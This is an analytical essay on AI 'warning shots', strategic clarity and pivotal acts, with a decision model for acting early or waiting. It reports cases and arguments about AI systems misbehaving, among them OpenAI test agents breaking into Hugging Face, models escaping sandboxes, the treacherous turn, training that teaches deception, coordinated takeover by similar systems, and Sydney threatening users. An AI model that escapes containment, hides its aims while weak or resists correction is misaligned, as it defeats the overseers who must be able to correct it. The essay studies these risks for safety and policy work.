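# AI warning shots and strategic clarity: should the prospect of a visible incident change whether to act early or wait?

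## What a warning shot is and which decision it affects

Some researchers, company executives and officials think AI systems far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Such systems might pursue unintended goals and escape control, or people might use them to do enormous damage. Anyone who takes this seriously has to decide when to act. Acting now means relying on arguments, forecasts and laboratory tests that many informed people find unconvincing, and perhaps making large sacrifices to prevent a danger that turns out to be smaller than expected or different in kind. Waiting allows time for the evidence to improve and for other people to be persuaded, but the evidence may come too late to use.

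Much therefore depends on whether an event will settle the matter in the meantime. Such an event is usually called a warning shot. It is short of catastrophe but shows, or people take it to show, that far worse harm from AI is possible. If a clear warning shot will probably come in time, waiting seems to do fairly little harm. If one probably won't, waiting means giving up the chance to act and gaining very little.

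*Preparing for a warning shot* describes a view common in early AI safety research that all useful work has to be done before the evidence appears, because by then the outcome is already fixed. The post links this view mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and considers the assumption behind it weaker than it used to be. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) still urges people not to wait, but for a different reason, which is that a warning may come and fail to produce an adequate response. It suggests that so many people do wait partly because the harms AI causes today look nothing like the harms they are being asked to prevent.

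### What counts as a warning shot

AISafety.info's Q&A page *What is a "warning shot"?* defines the term as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk. It traces the first use in the AI safety literature to Paul Christiano's 2019 article *What failure looks like*. It notes that some people apply the term to any AI-caused event that raises concern, while others reserve it for disasters such as mass death. If operators caught a system trying to break out of its safeguards before it did any harm, only the first group would call that a warning shot. A few writers hold nearly the opposite of the disaster view. They take the metaphor literally and exclude any event that kills people, because a warning shot hits nobody.

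The AISafety.info definition also counts an event as a warning shot only if it has raised concern, so it makes no sense to ask whether people would ignore one. The definition given at the start drops that condition. It covers an event that revealed a grave danger but that hardly anyone noticed, and also an event that frightened a whole country on thin evidence. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which released a negligible amount of radiation, is closer to the second kind. AISafety.info lists it as a turning point in how Americans saw nuclear risk, "for better or worse".

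Very different kinds of events can qualify as warning shots. One kind is actual harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* recounts how, in 2025 and 2026, AI coding agents exploited software weaknesses in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies that exposed large amounts of private data. Another kind is a near miss, where serious harm was possible but did not follow. AISafety.info gives the hypothetical example of a human-level system that tries and fails to take over a data centre. An alarming test result might be an experiment showing that AI tools greatly increase the number of people able to develop a dangerous pathogen. A display of capability can also qualify, even if it involves no harm. The 2026 post suggests a mock dogfight in which one drone flying on AI-written software beats ten drones running the previous best software.

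Real events are harder to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did limited damage. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It caused actual harm, but most of the alarm was about what the same behaviour could have done inside a hospital or a power grid.

### Visibility, attribution and timing

An event can change a decision only if the decision-makers hear about it, connect it to AI, and still have time to respond.

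Incidents stay out of public view more often than the public record suggests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that the July breach looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Models had already escaped from sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers run them, but only insiders knew. Similarly, even a startling advance in military uses of AI may be known only to people with a security clearance.

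Attribution is the public judgement that AI, and not only a careless firm or a human attacker, caused an event. This judgement can be wrong in either direction. It can also lag, even in a quick case. Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a much harder case, a pandemic that someone started with AI help. Few events would be more vivid, but the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed after 15 to 35 million excess deaths, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of it. The company whose model had helped might not have kept the conversations, or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models. Even when the cause is easier to trace, the public can blame the wrong party. If armed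 police robots fired on a crowd, people might blame the manufacturer and the police department and never think about the AI research that made the robots possible.

Timing concerns the point of no return, after which a response comes too late to prevent the outcome it targets. A severe pandemic could occupy governments for years while AI development continued at nearly its old pace, so even a correctly attributed disaster might use up the time available to respond.

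How much time there is depends on the decisive period, when choices about very powerful AI largely fix the outcome. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021), who then led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a plausible "AI crunch time" of one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that matter most. Muehlhauser guessed that if such a period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. The paper presents these as personal guesses and doesn't argue for them. Raemon, in *Acute Risk Period*, uses that phrase for the part of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilization. The two periods need not coincide, since people could settle the outcome, well or badly, long before the danger has passed.

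### Strategic clarity

Even if people have seen an incident, blame AI for it and still have time to act, they may not know what to do. Strategic clarity is how well decision-makers know, and agree on, what the danger is, how near it is and what would reduce it.

"Strategic clarity" has no settled definition, and writers have mostly applied the term to their own field. Muehlhauser used it to mean knowing which "intermediate goals" are worth pursuing, where these are goals that could be achieved fairly soon and would improve the odds of a good outcome later. After hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of AI governance, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. *Components of strategic clarity* (Maas, 2022) set a higher bar, requiring a detailed working model of both the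 technology and the politics, with a roadmap that follows from it. Maas treated agreement separately, as "strategic consensus", and added "strategic coherence", which requires only that different groups' efforts do not catastrophically interfere with one another. On this account, a field could perhaps manage without consensus if several groups each had a clear plan and the plans did not conflict.

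Strategic clarity in the broader sense includes knowing the danger, agreeing on it and knowing what to do. An incident may provide the first without the other two. Many AI governance specialists, for example, accepted the danger long ago without needing an incident, but limited strategic clarity still seemed to be a key bottleneck in their community. For that reason, the research group Rethink Priorities ran its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in late 2022. It asked 229 people whom it had reason to think knowledgeable for their overall plan and their views on 53 possible intermediate goals, and received 107 responses.

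People can also draw different lessons from the same incident. An AI-driven cyberattack may convince one official that development should slow down and another that defenders urgently need better AI. After the Hugging Face breach, one specialist Booth interviewed emphasized the high threshold in state laws for reporting incidents, another emphasized test environments that were never truly sealed, and a third emphasized preparing for a world in which even the best containment fails.

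The term "risk awareness moment", from 2023, helps distinguish an event from its effect on people. It means a point after which the relevant audience is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though by no means certain. A failing AI system or a book could bring it about, or opinion could shift gradually with no single trigger. Different audiences may reach this point separately, and some may never reach it. An agreement between laboratories might need only their leaders to reach it, whereas national regulation would need people in government and perhaps the wider public to do so. Warning shots and risk awareness moments can therefore each occur without the other.

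A warning shot also differs from a policy window, a short period in which a major policy change becomes politically possible. Besides worry, a window requires that someone has a workable proposal ready and that political conditions favour it.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Two further terms describe possible responses. Yudkowsky coined "pivotal act" in a 2015 entry on the website Arbital to mean an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry marked the term as "guarded", so readers should not stretch its definition. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) explains that the term needs this protection because, when someone shows that a project matters less than its backers had hoped, the backers will want to argue that it is still relevant through a longer chain of effects, and almost anything is relevant through a long enough chain.

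The Arbital entry's examples show what counts as a pivotal act. An AI that could only prove mathematical theorems would not count, because advances in mathematics may help make AI safe but would be one contribution among a great many. An AI that copied human researchers into computers would count, because the copies could work on the problem for decades or centuries instead of rushing, and that alone might decide the result. Delaying powerful AI by a few years or decades is not a pivotal act by this standard, although people use the term that way, which the 2022 post criticizes. A reply to the post adds that a delay can count if it comes with a second plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

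This original meaning doesn't specify who acts or how. According to AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the phrase now typically refers to a unilateral action, taken with the help of powerful AI, that greatly reduces the risk from AI, for example by destroying the computing hardware that further development needs. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, "burn all GPUs" (the chips on which AI systems run), fits both meanings. The sense that matters for the choice between acting early and waiting combines the two, and refers to one large action by a small group that ends the period of acute danger from AI.

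*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) distinguishes a result from the way it is reached. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters can physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If a single institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. A pivotal process would reach the same result through many steps by many people and institutions, with several states and companies each putting part of the system in place, such as by designing or installing the emitters. Critch asked readers to assume that the system would be enough to make humanity safe, since the point concerned only how it came about.

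A coalition that divides the work among many actors can be just as coercive as a single laboratory. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

### When to act and who acts

When to act and who acts are separate questions, so these plans can combine early or late action with few or many actors. People tend to conflate the two questions. They picture a pivotal act as something a few actors do early, and a shared response as something many institutions build late, after events have persuaded them.

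| | A few act | Many act |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before any decisive incident | A pivotal act: one laboratory or government ends the danger on its own initiative. | Early collective action: states and companies agree on limits in advance. |
| Late, after an incident | One government or company takes alarm and imposes controls alone. | States and companies build common rules once an incident has persuaded them. |

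A pivotal process belongs in the right-hand column and can begin in either row. Merging the two questions leaves out the upper right cell, which is early action that requires a great many people to agree. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave an example in its 2024 communications strategy, where it announced that it aimed to persuade the leading governments to halt work on the most advanced AI everywhere while a halt could still help.

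The prospect of a warning shot affects a small group and a coalition differently. A small group that can act alone needs to convince only itself, so waiting mainly gives it better information about the danger. A coalition has to win over people who currently disagree, and a visible incident might persuade them when years of argument have not.

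## A simple model of acting now or waiting for a warning

Suppose a small group, perhaps one laboratory or one government, could take drastic action on AI today. It can act alone, or wait and hope that a warning shot persuades everyone else. Five probabilities are enough to compare the two choices. A "good outcome" means getting through the decisive period without a catastrophe.

- E is the chance of a good outcome if the small group acts now.
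- C is the chance if the group waits and effective coordination follows a warning.
- L is the chance if the group waits and no such coordination follows.
- w is the chance that a warning comes in time.
- q is the chance that a warning which comes in time then produces effective coordination.

Waiting leads to coordination with probability w × q, written wq. The overall chance of a good outcome from waiting is therefore wq × C + (1 − wq) × L. So long as C is larger than L, this beats acting now when

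wq > (E − L) / (C − L).

The numerator is what the group loses by waiting if coordination never comes. The denominator is how much difference coordination makes. If E is lower than L, waiting is better whatever w and q are. If E is higher than C, the right-hand side is above 1, so no warning could make waiting worthwhile.

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. If E is 0.40, C is 0.70 and L is 0.20, the threshold is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40.

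| L | w | q | wq | Threshold | Good outcome if the group waits | Better choice (E = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Act now |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.42 | Wait |

The top two rows differ only in q. For someone who is fairly sure that a warning will come (w = 0.7), waiting is the better choice only if they also believe the warning has more than a 57% chance of working. Below w = 0.40, waiting is the worse choice even if a response is guaranteed. An argument for waiting therefore needs an estimate of q as well as confidence that "something will happen first", and past disasters are the main evidence about q.

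The warning is no more likely to work in the bottom row than in the top one, but L has risen from 0.20 to 0.35, which cuts the threshold to 0.14 and reverses the decision. Raising C by the same amount, to 0.85, would have lowered the threshold to only 0.31. With these numbers, keeping a decent late option matters as much as expecting a warning.

L includes whatever the small group could still do on its own later. If its drastic act would work as well in five years as today, L would be at least as high as E, and the group would lose nothing by waiting. So the case for acting now depends on the opportunity closing, for example because rivals are catching up or because AI systems will soon be too capable or too widespread to stop. Someone who doubts that the opportunity is closing can reject early action even if they think warning shots are unlikely.

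### Trying for agreement first

The inequality leaves out early collective action. Let a be the chance that an attempt at it succeeds, and suppose that success is worth as much as coordination after a warning, 0.70. If a failed attempt does no harm and leaves the group with the same choice between acting alone and waiting, trying first is at least as good as not trying, however small a is. With a = 0.1 and a fallback worth 0.40, trying first is worth 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.43.

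But a failed attempt usually does some harm. Campaigners who predict a disaster that does not arrive may lose credibility, and officials may then discount a real warning. Negotiations use up time in which the small group could have acted. They also alert rivals, who may hurry, and they give opponents of regulation a reason to organize. A weak agreement might even take the place of a stronger one that an incident would have made possible.

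Lost credibility is the easiest of these to put into the model. In the middle row of the table, waiting gives about 0.45. If a failed campaign lowered q from 0.7 to 0.5, waiting would be worth only 0.375, so the group would fall back on acting alone, which gives 0.40. The failure would leave the group about 0.045 worse off, and the attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 15%. That threshold is low, but some proposals for a worldwide halt might not meet it, and a larger loss of credibility or time would raise it. A coalition that is already pressing for limits has probably suffered most of these losses, which makes stopping less attractive than never having started.

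### Option value

Economists have studied choices like this for half a century. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that a planner can either preserve or develop. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in two periods. Development is irreversible, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. Preserving the land leaves the choice open, and by the start of the second period the planner knows what each use is worth.

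Suppose untouched land will be worth 10 in the second period, and a development will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal odds. Building early also brings in an extra 4 in the first period. A planner who works only with averages values building now at 4 + 8 = 12 and preserving at 10, and so builds. But a planner who preserves will learn the development's value before choosing again, then build if it is 16 and keep the land, worth 10, if it is 0. Preserving is therefore worth (16 + 10) / 2 = 13 on average, which is more than 12. The difference between 13 and 10 is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. It can never be negative, because a planner can always ignore the new information.

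Fisher points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that the information has value only because postponing is still possible. Both conditions can fail with AI. The decision-maker might never learn anything, which corresponds to a low w. Or they might learn it when they can no longer do anything useful, which corresponds to a low L and to warnings that arrive too late to count towards w.

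The land model also assumes that nobody else can build while the planner waits. A small group considering a drastic act against AI faces two irreversible events, its own act and the arrival of very powerful AI, which other people keep building in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning counts against rushing into either. It would be a fairly direct argument for going slowly if a world government controlled all AI development. But it gives much less guidance to a group that can delay only its own act, because waiting avoids one irreversible event and may allow the other.

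David Collingridge described the same difficulty in technology policy in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing course is slow and expensive. Waiting for a warning shot means accepting this slower, more expensive change in exchange for a clearer view of the effects. A visible incident would help most if it came from systems advanced enough to reveal the danger but not yet entrenched.

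Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to the work of reducing risk. People are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so specific research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk, or address the right one in the wrong way. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. Correcting a mistaken course, training people, and building a movement or political influence that can later be used for whatever turns out to matter all benefit from an early start. Research that must go through a long series of stages may also need to start early. Ord later added a point from Owen Cotton-Barratt that if the risk arrives early, little work will have been done on it, so each hour spent on that possibility counts for more.

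Ord's division suggests using the waiting period to build influence and train people, which the simple model leaves out. Both can raise q and L whether or not anyone predicts the warning correctly. The nearsightedness argument has weakened because more than twelve years have passed since Ord made it. He was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

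### What silence proves

A group that waits also has to interpret the absence of a warning. If several years pass without an alarming incident, the group may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. That conclusion is better justified if a real danger would have been likely to produce a warning by then.

Suppose, again for illustration, that someone starts with a 50% belief that AI is dangerous. Over the next few years a warning is 60% likely if there is danger. If there is none, a false alarm is still 10% likely. Silence then has probability 0.40 in the dangerous world and 0.90 in the safe one. By Bayes' rule the belief in danger, given silence, is

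(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.31.

That drop is large enough to matter. But dangerous systems may hide the problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims. If the chance of a warning in the dangerous world is 15% instead of 60%, silence lowers the belief in danger only from 50% to 49%. At 10%, silence would not change the belief, and below 10% it would be slight evidence of danger.

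Hiding also makes an actual warning weaker evidence of danger. A warning would raise the belief in danger from 50% to 86% with the 60% figure, but only to 60% with the 15% figure, because false alarms would then make up a large share of all alarms. If dangerous systems conceal their faults, w is therefore lower, and q is probably lower too, because sceptics would have better grounds for doubting any warning.

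### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Several economists have built this kind of updating into models of how fast society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers society's belief that one is coming, so the best plan is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

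In the model's numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, the expected wait is 20 years, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability that one is coming falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%. The faster technology deserves more caution because, in the model, damage grows with capability. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

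Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives with time at the same rate however widely people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only through real use. In his two-period model of learning by doing, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. When society can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours adopting faster. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with probability 40%, damage of 3. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. Society can then drop AI if it is harmful and otherwise keep the benefit of 1. That option is worth 0.6 on average in the second period,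 or 0.54 with a 10% discount for the delay, so full adoption yields an average net gain of 0.34 over the two periods.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who would otherwise have fully adopted the technology becomes more cautious, as in Acemoglu and Lensman, but one who would have refused it may want to adopt a little in order to learn.

This matters for w because, if warnings come mainly from use, a pause in deployment also delays the warnings, and a quiet period after a pause proves very little. Someone who wants both a pause and a warning shot may have to choose between them or rely on laboratory tests for evidence. However, the argument for speed holds only if society can survive and undo the harms. That is at least plausible for the harms Gans mostly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, but the argument does not carry over to a system that no one can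 switch off.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They model a firm that scales up a technology, cannot scale it back, and learns both from scaling and from time passing. Some side effects appear only after the technology has been in use at a certain scale for long enough, so neither kind of learning can wholly replace the other. They prove that a regulator who knows less than the firm, and does not fully know the firm's motives, gets the best guaranteed result by capping the technology's growth in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. In the simple model, such a speed limit would leave more time for a warning and keep L higher if none came. But it needs a regulator with the power to enforce it, and getting one is much of what early collective action would have to achieve.

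All three models also skip the step that q represents, in effect setting q to 1. In Acemoglu and Lensman, every sector that can switch back after the disaster does so at once. In Gans, the planner stops adoption as soon as a harm appears. This assumption is reasonable for studying what an ideal regulator should do, but it makes the conclusions about the benefits of learning optimistic for a world where people might see the evidence and argue about it.

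### When information makes a race more dangerous

More information never hurts a single decision-maker, as in the model so far, but it can hurt when there are competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At its maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

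Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety does. If neither knows either team's capability, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak reduces safety to keep up, and when capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival does the same. But when enmity is low and skimping on safety gives a large advantage, public knowledge can be less dangerous than private knowledge, although complete ignorance is still the safest.

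The information in this model is about capability, and the teams already know how dangerous their choices are, so the result does not show that learning about danger makes a race worse. It applies to warning shots because many of them would reveal both danger and capability. If an AI system broke out of a test environment and into outside networks, the incident would reveal a failure of control and also how capable its developer's systems had become. A rival government might react mainly to the capability. The drone dogfight mentioned earlier would be an even clearer case, because it displays a capability without any accident.

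Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and concludes that warning shots will not slow a winner-take-all race. Two states can each deploy very powerful AI. The leader gains the prize if the AI is safe, but if it isn't, both states suffer the catastrophe. Because a state suffers the same harm whether it leads or follows, its choice between the two depends only on the prize, the chance that the AI is safe, and the cost of building it. Suppose building costs 1, each side loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. A state will then race for any prize above 2, although racing has a positive expected value only for prizes above 12. If each side would instead lose 20, racing has a positive expected value only for prizes above 22, but a state will still race for any prize above 2. If each state thinks itself the more careful one,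 a larger catastrophe even gives it more reason to get there before its rival.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, so that holding back does nothing to prevent disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), however, a high enough risk of catastrophe makes a pause each state's best response, so an incident that raised both states' estimates of the risk could stop the race. Even in Tan's model, an incident could have some effect by lowering the states' estimate of the chance that the AI is safe. Halving that chance doubles the prize needed to make racing worthwhile, but this would restrain a state only if it already considered the prize fairly modest.

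Tan proposes penalizing whoever deploys unsafe AI and sharing the winner's gains with the loser. If the two states split the gains equally, neither has a reason to go first. For q, this suggests that alarm alone may do little to make rivals coordinate, and that a warning is more likely to produce coordination if someone has already worked out terms under which both sides gain from restraint.

### What the model leaves out

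The inequality treats w and q as fixed and separate, but in practice raising one probably lowers the other. Small incidents are more likely to come in time but less likely to prompt a response. An event terrible enough to guarantee a response may come too late, or may itself be most of the harm people hoped to prevent. In the model, a warning shot that kills ten thousand people is still a success if coordination follows.

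The model also includes only one decision. A real group could wait a year and look again, so it would want to know how quickly E is falling, which a single comparison doesn't show. Other groups may be making the same calculation. If several could each act alone, the one that overestimates E the most is likely to act first, whatever the others conclude.

In the model, shifts of opinion that need no incident appear only as part of L. The model leaves out the losses that delay causes for people who would have benefited from advanced AI sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers timing from the standpoint of people alive today and treats minimizing existential risk as a separate question. Someone who gives much weight to those people's interests could accept every probability in the table and still want to move faster.

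Finally, E, C and L are each averages over worlds where the danger is real and worlds where it is not. A drastic act might save the first kind of world and badly damage the second, and a single figure of 0.40 does not show how much of each outcome it includes. Two people who agree on that figure may disagree completely about what they would learn from a warning. If one doubts that the danger exists and the other doubts that the act would work, a warning shot would resolve only the first person's doubt.

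## Arguments about whether a warning will come in time and be understood

Estimates of w (the chance that a warning comes in time) and q (the chance that it then produces effective coordination) rest largely on arguments about how AI will develop and how people react to bad news. The arguments about w grew out of a long dispute over "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

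### Gradual progress and early failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% it takes about 23 years. He argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would already transform economies and armies. If he is right, AI will have visibly changed the world before governments face the most dangerous systems. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

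World output has not begun to grow at anywhere near that rate. Even if it did, that would show only that AI was powerful, and systems would have to fail in public to show that it is dangerous. A slow takeoff makes such failures likely too, because companies would deploy many flawed systems widely before any of them could cause a catastrophe. One reply to the forum question *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* predicts that AI employees will embezzle money, AI assistants will threaten their users and AI soldiers will desert. Such failures would be rare, but with so many systems in use, some would make the news.

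The questioner doubted this, arguing that there is only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one strong enough to succeed if it tried to take over, and that an AI in that range would probably know it and wait. The reply was that the range may be narrow if the frightening event has to be the conquest of a country, but not if killing many people is enough, because many humans can do the second but not the first. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face supports the reply, since OpenAI's agents did real damage outside a laboratory without coming close to being unstoppable.

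Some flawed systems would also have no reason to wait, such as an AI that cared only about the next hour. Another AI might not understand that it runs on a physical machine, so it might cut off its own power during an attack.

Christiano's 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that developers train AI systems to produce impressive results, which weeds out systems that hide their abilities. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can design molecular machines. The argument is fairly convincing for abilities but doesn't extend to aims, because an AI could display all its skill and still conceal what it would do if nobody could stop it. Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving this problem, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He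 expects plenty of evidence but is much less confident about the response.

### Systems that wait

The main argument against expecting a warning is the "treacherous turn", which Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While an AI with aims its developers would not accept is weak, it does best by cooperating, because they would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of safety, since an unsafe system waiting to gain strength would also behave well. Bostrom added that people could draw the wrong lesson from ordinary accidents. If early systems crash vehicles and cleverer ones do not, people may conclude that cleverer AI is safer, and place the most trust in the first system able to deceive them.

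*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, an article on the blog Cold Takes, describes how ordinary training, though meant to remove bad behaviour, could teach a model to hide it. Its example is a hypothetical model called Alex that understands how its developers train it and how they think. Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe. In some situations it also gets more reward by deceiving the people who judge it, because they make systematic mistakes.

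Bostrom's treacherous turn argument predicts that systems that are both patient and good at judging their own chances will give no warning. Systems that are neither could still fail earlier. Someone who thinks those failures would be informative can accept Bostrom's argument and still assign w a fairly high value.

A fast takeoff could prevent a useful warning even if no system hid anything, because the change from harmless to unstoppable might take only months or days. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that every invention has precursors but denied that they must come early enough to matter. For example, a pile of uranium and graphite almost sustained a chain reaction before the first nuclear reactor did, but only about an hour before. He also argued that smooth progress can produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will do nothing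 suspicious, because people would catch it, but a slightly more capable one that can hide everything may act. The operators would see nothing suspicious until the second system acted.

Even a visible failure may come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes the point of no return from extinction itself, and suggests that people could pass the first without noticing. One researcher quoted in the post said that an AI taking control of a data centre would change their mind, which the post considers probably too late. If the point of no return comes early, or takeoff is fast, people may understand the danger and respond with great energy, but too late to make a difference. In that case w is low, and better public understanding would not raise it.

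### How similar the leading systems will be

In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the speed of takeoff matters less than how similar the leading systems are to one another. He expected them to be very similar. Training a leading system costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies, and most other organizations will license it instead of training their own. Competitors will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each system to help build the next, so its aims are likely to carry over.

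If Hubinger is right, the leading systems will probably be all safe or all unsafe. Unsafe ones that had learned to deceive could coordinate, wait, and then turn on people all at once, irreversibly. Engineers can usually learn from a first failure because it is local. An airline, for example, can ground one type of aircraft and keep flying the others. Near-identical AI systems might not produce a local failure to learn from, so developers would have to make the first very advanced system safe before releasing it.

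A critic in the comments listed five ways a warning about deception could still happen. A system too incompetent to have definite aims might misbehave in a way that showed what a stronger one would do. A deceptive system might bungle its plan, or might gamble on a poor plan because its developer was about to replace it. A researcher or another AI might expose it. The critic thought that similarity between AI systems reduced only the chance of exposure by another AI. Hubinger replied that it also made bungling less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to get wrong, and made gambling less likely, because a system loses little if its replacement shares its goals.

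Hubinger and the critic also meant different things by a warning. Hubinger counted only obvious harm from a system already in use. The critic also counted a deceptive model caught by researchers in the laboratory, because this might be enough to convince experts. Hubinger did not expect similarity between AI systems to make laboratory discoveries rarer, so even if he is right, his argument does not apply to that kind of warning.

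Another commenter defended Hubinger with the example of a ship's captain who suspects a mutiny. Discontent may grow for months, but the crew keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. In the same way, if AI systems become good at deceiving people and at judging their own chances before they become able to seize power, their first attempt will succeed. The critic accepted this but thought it proved little, because people deceive one another all the time for much smaller gains. An AI might, for instance, trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. The defender answered that the company would then shut the AI down, so the trick would have to benefit the AI quickly or help it escape.

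The critic eventually gave odds for warnings of different sizes. These odds assume that ability does not jump suddenly and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of such damage are doing a significant amount of work.

| Size of the warning | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Some real damage, but mostly embarrassment and loss of trust | 95% |
| Comparable to things the law punishes | 90% |
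| A great deal of damage, and huge news | 60% |
| An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, but they help explain why the dispute about w has lasted so long. Someone thinking of the top row and someone thinking of the bottom row can give opposite answers without disagreeing. Much of the real disagreement is about q. The defender of the mutiny example also expected small warnings, but thought they would only moderately increase caution.

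Similarity could also have an advantage that Hubinger's argument leaves out, because a serious fault in one of several nearly identical systems is evidence about all of them. If the leading systems differ, more of them are likely to fail visibly, but each company can treat a rival's failure as the rival's problem. Similarity may therefore lower w and raise q.

### Whether people would recognize a warning

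Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the main function of a fire alarm is to make it socially acceptable to leave, rather than to tell people about a fire. An alarm does this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Without one, people who notice smoke stay in their seats because others look calm. Yudkowsky expected no event to make it similarly acceptable to act on human-level AI. Experts would go on disagreeing about how near it was, and anyone who acted early would risk looking foolish.

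This argument predicts that people will respond late as a group, though a few individuals will act sooner. It concerns how near powerful AI is, which people can dispute almost indefinitely. An incident that hurts people is harder to ignore than a new capability, so the argument is somewhat weaker against warning shots than against technical milestones. A trusted institution could also provide the missing alarm by announcing that AI had crossed a threshold.

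The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, predicting that there will be no warning shots because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and threatened users. Since everybody knew Sydney could not carry out its threats, many people found them funny. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and Sydney became the subject of songs and jokes.

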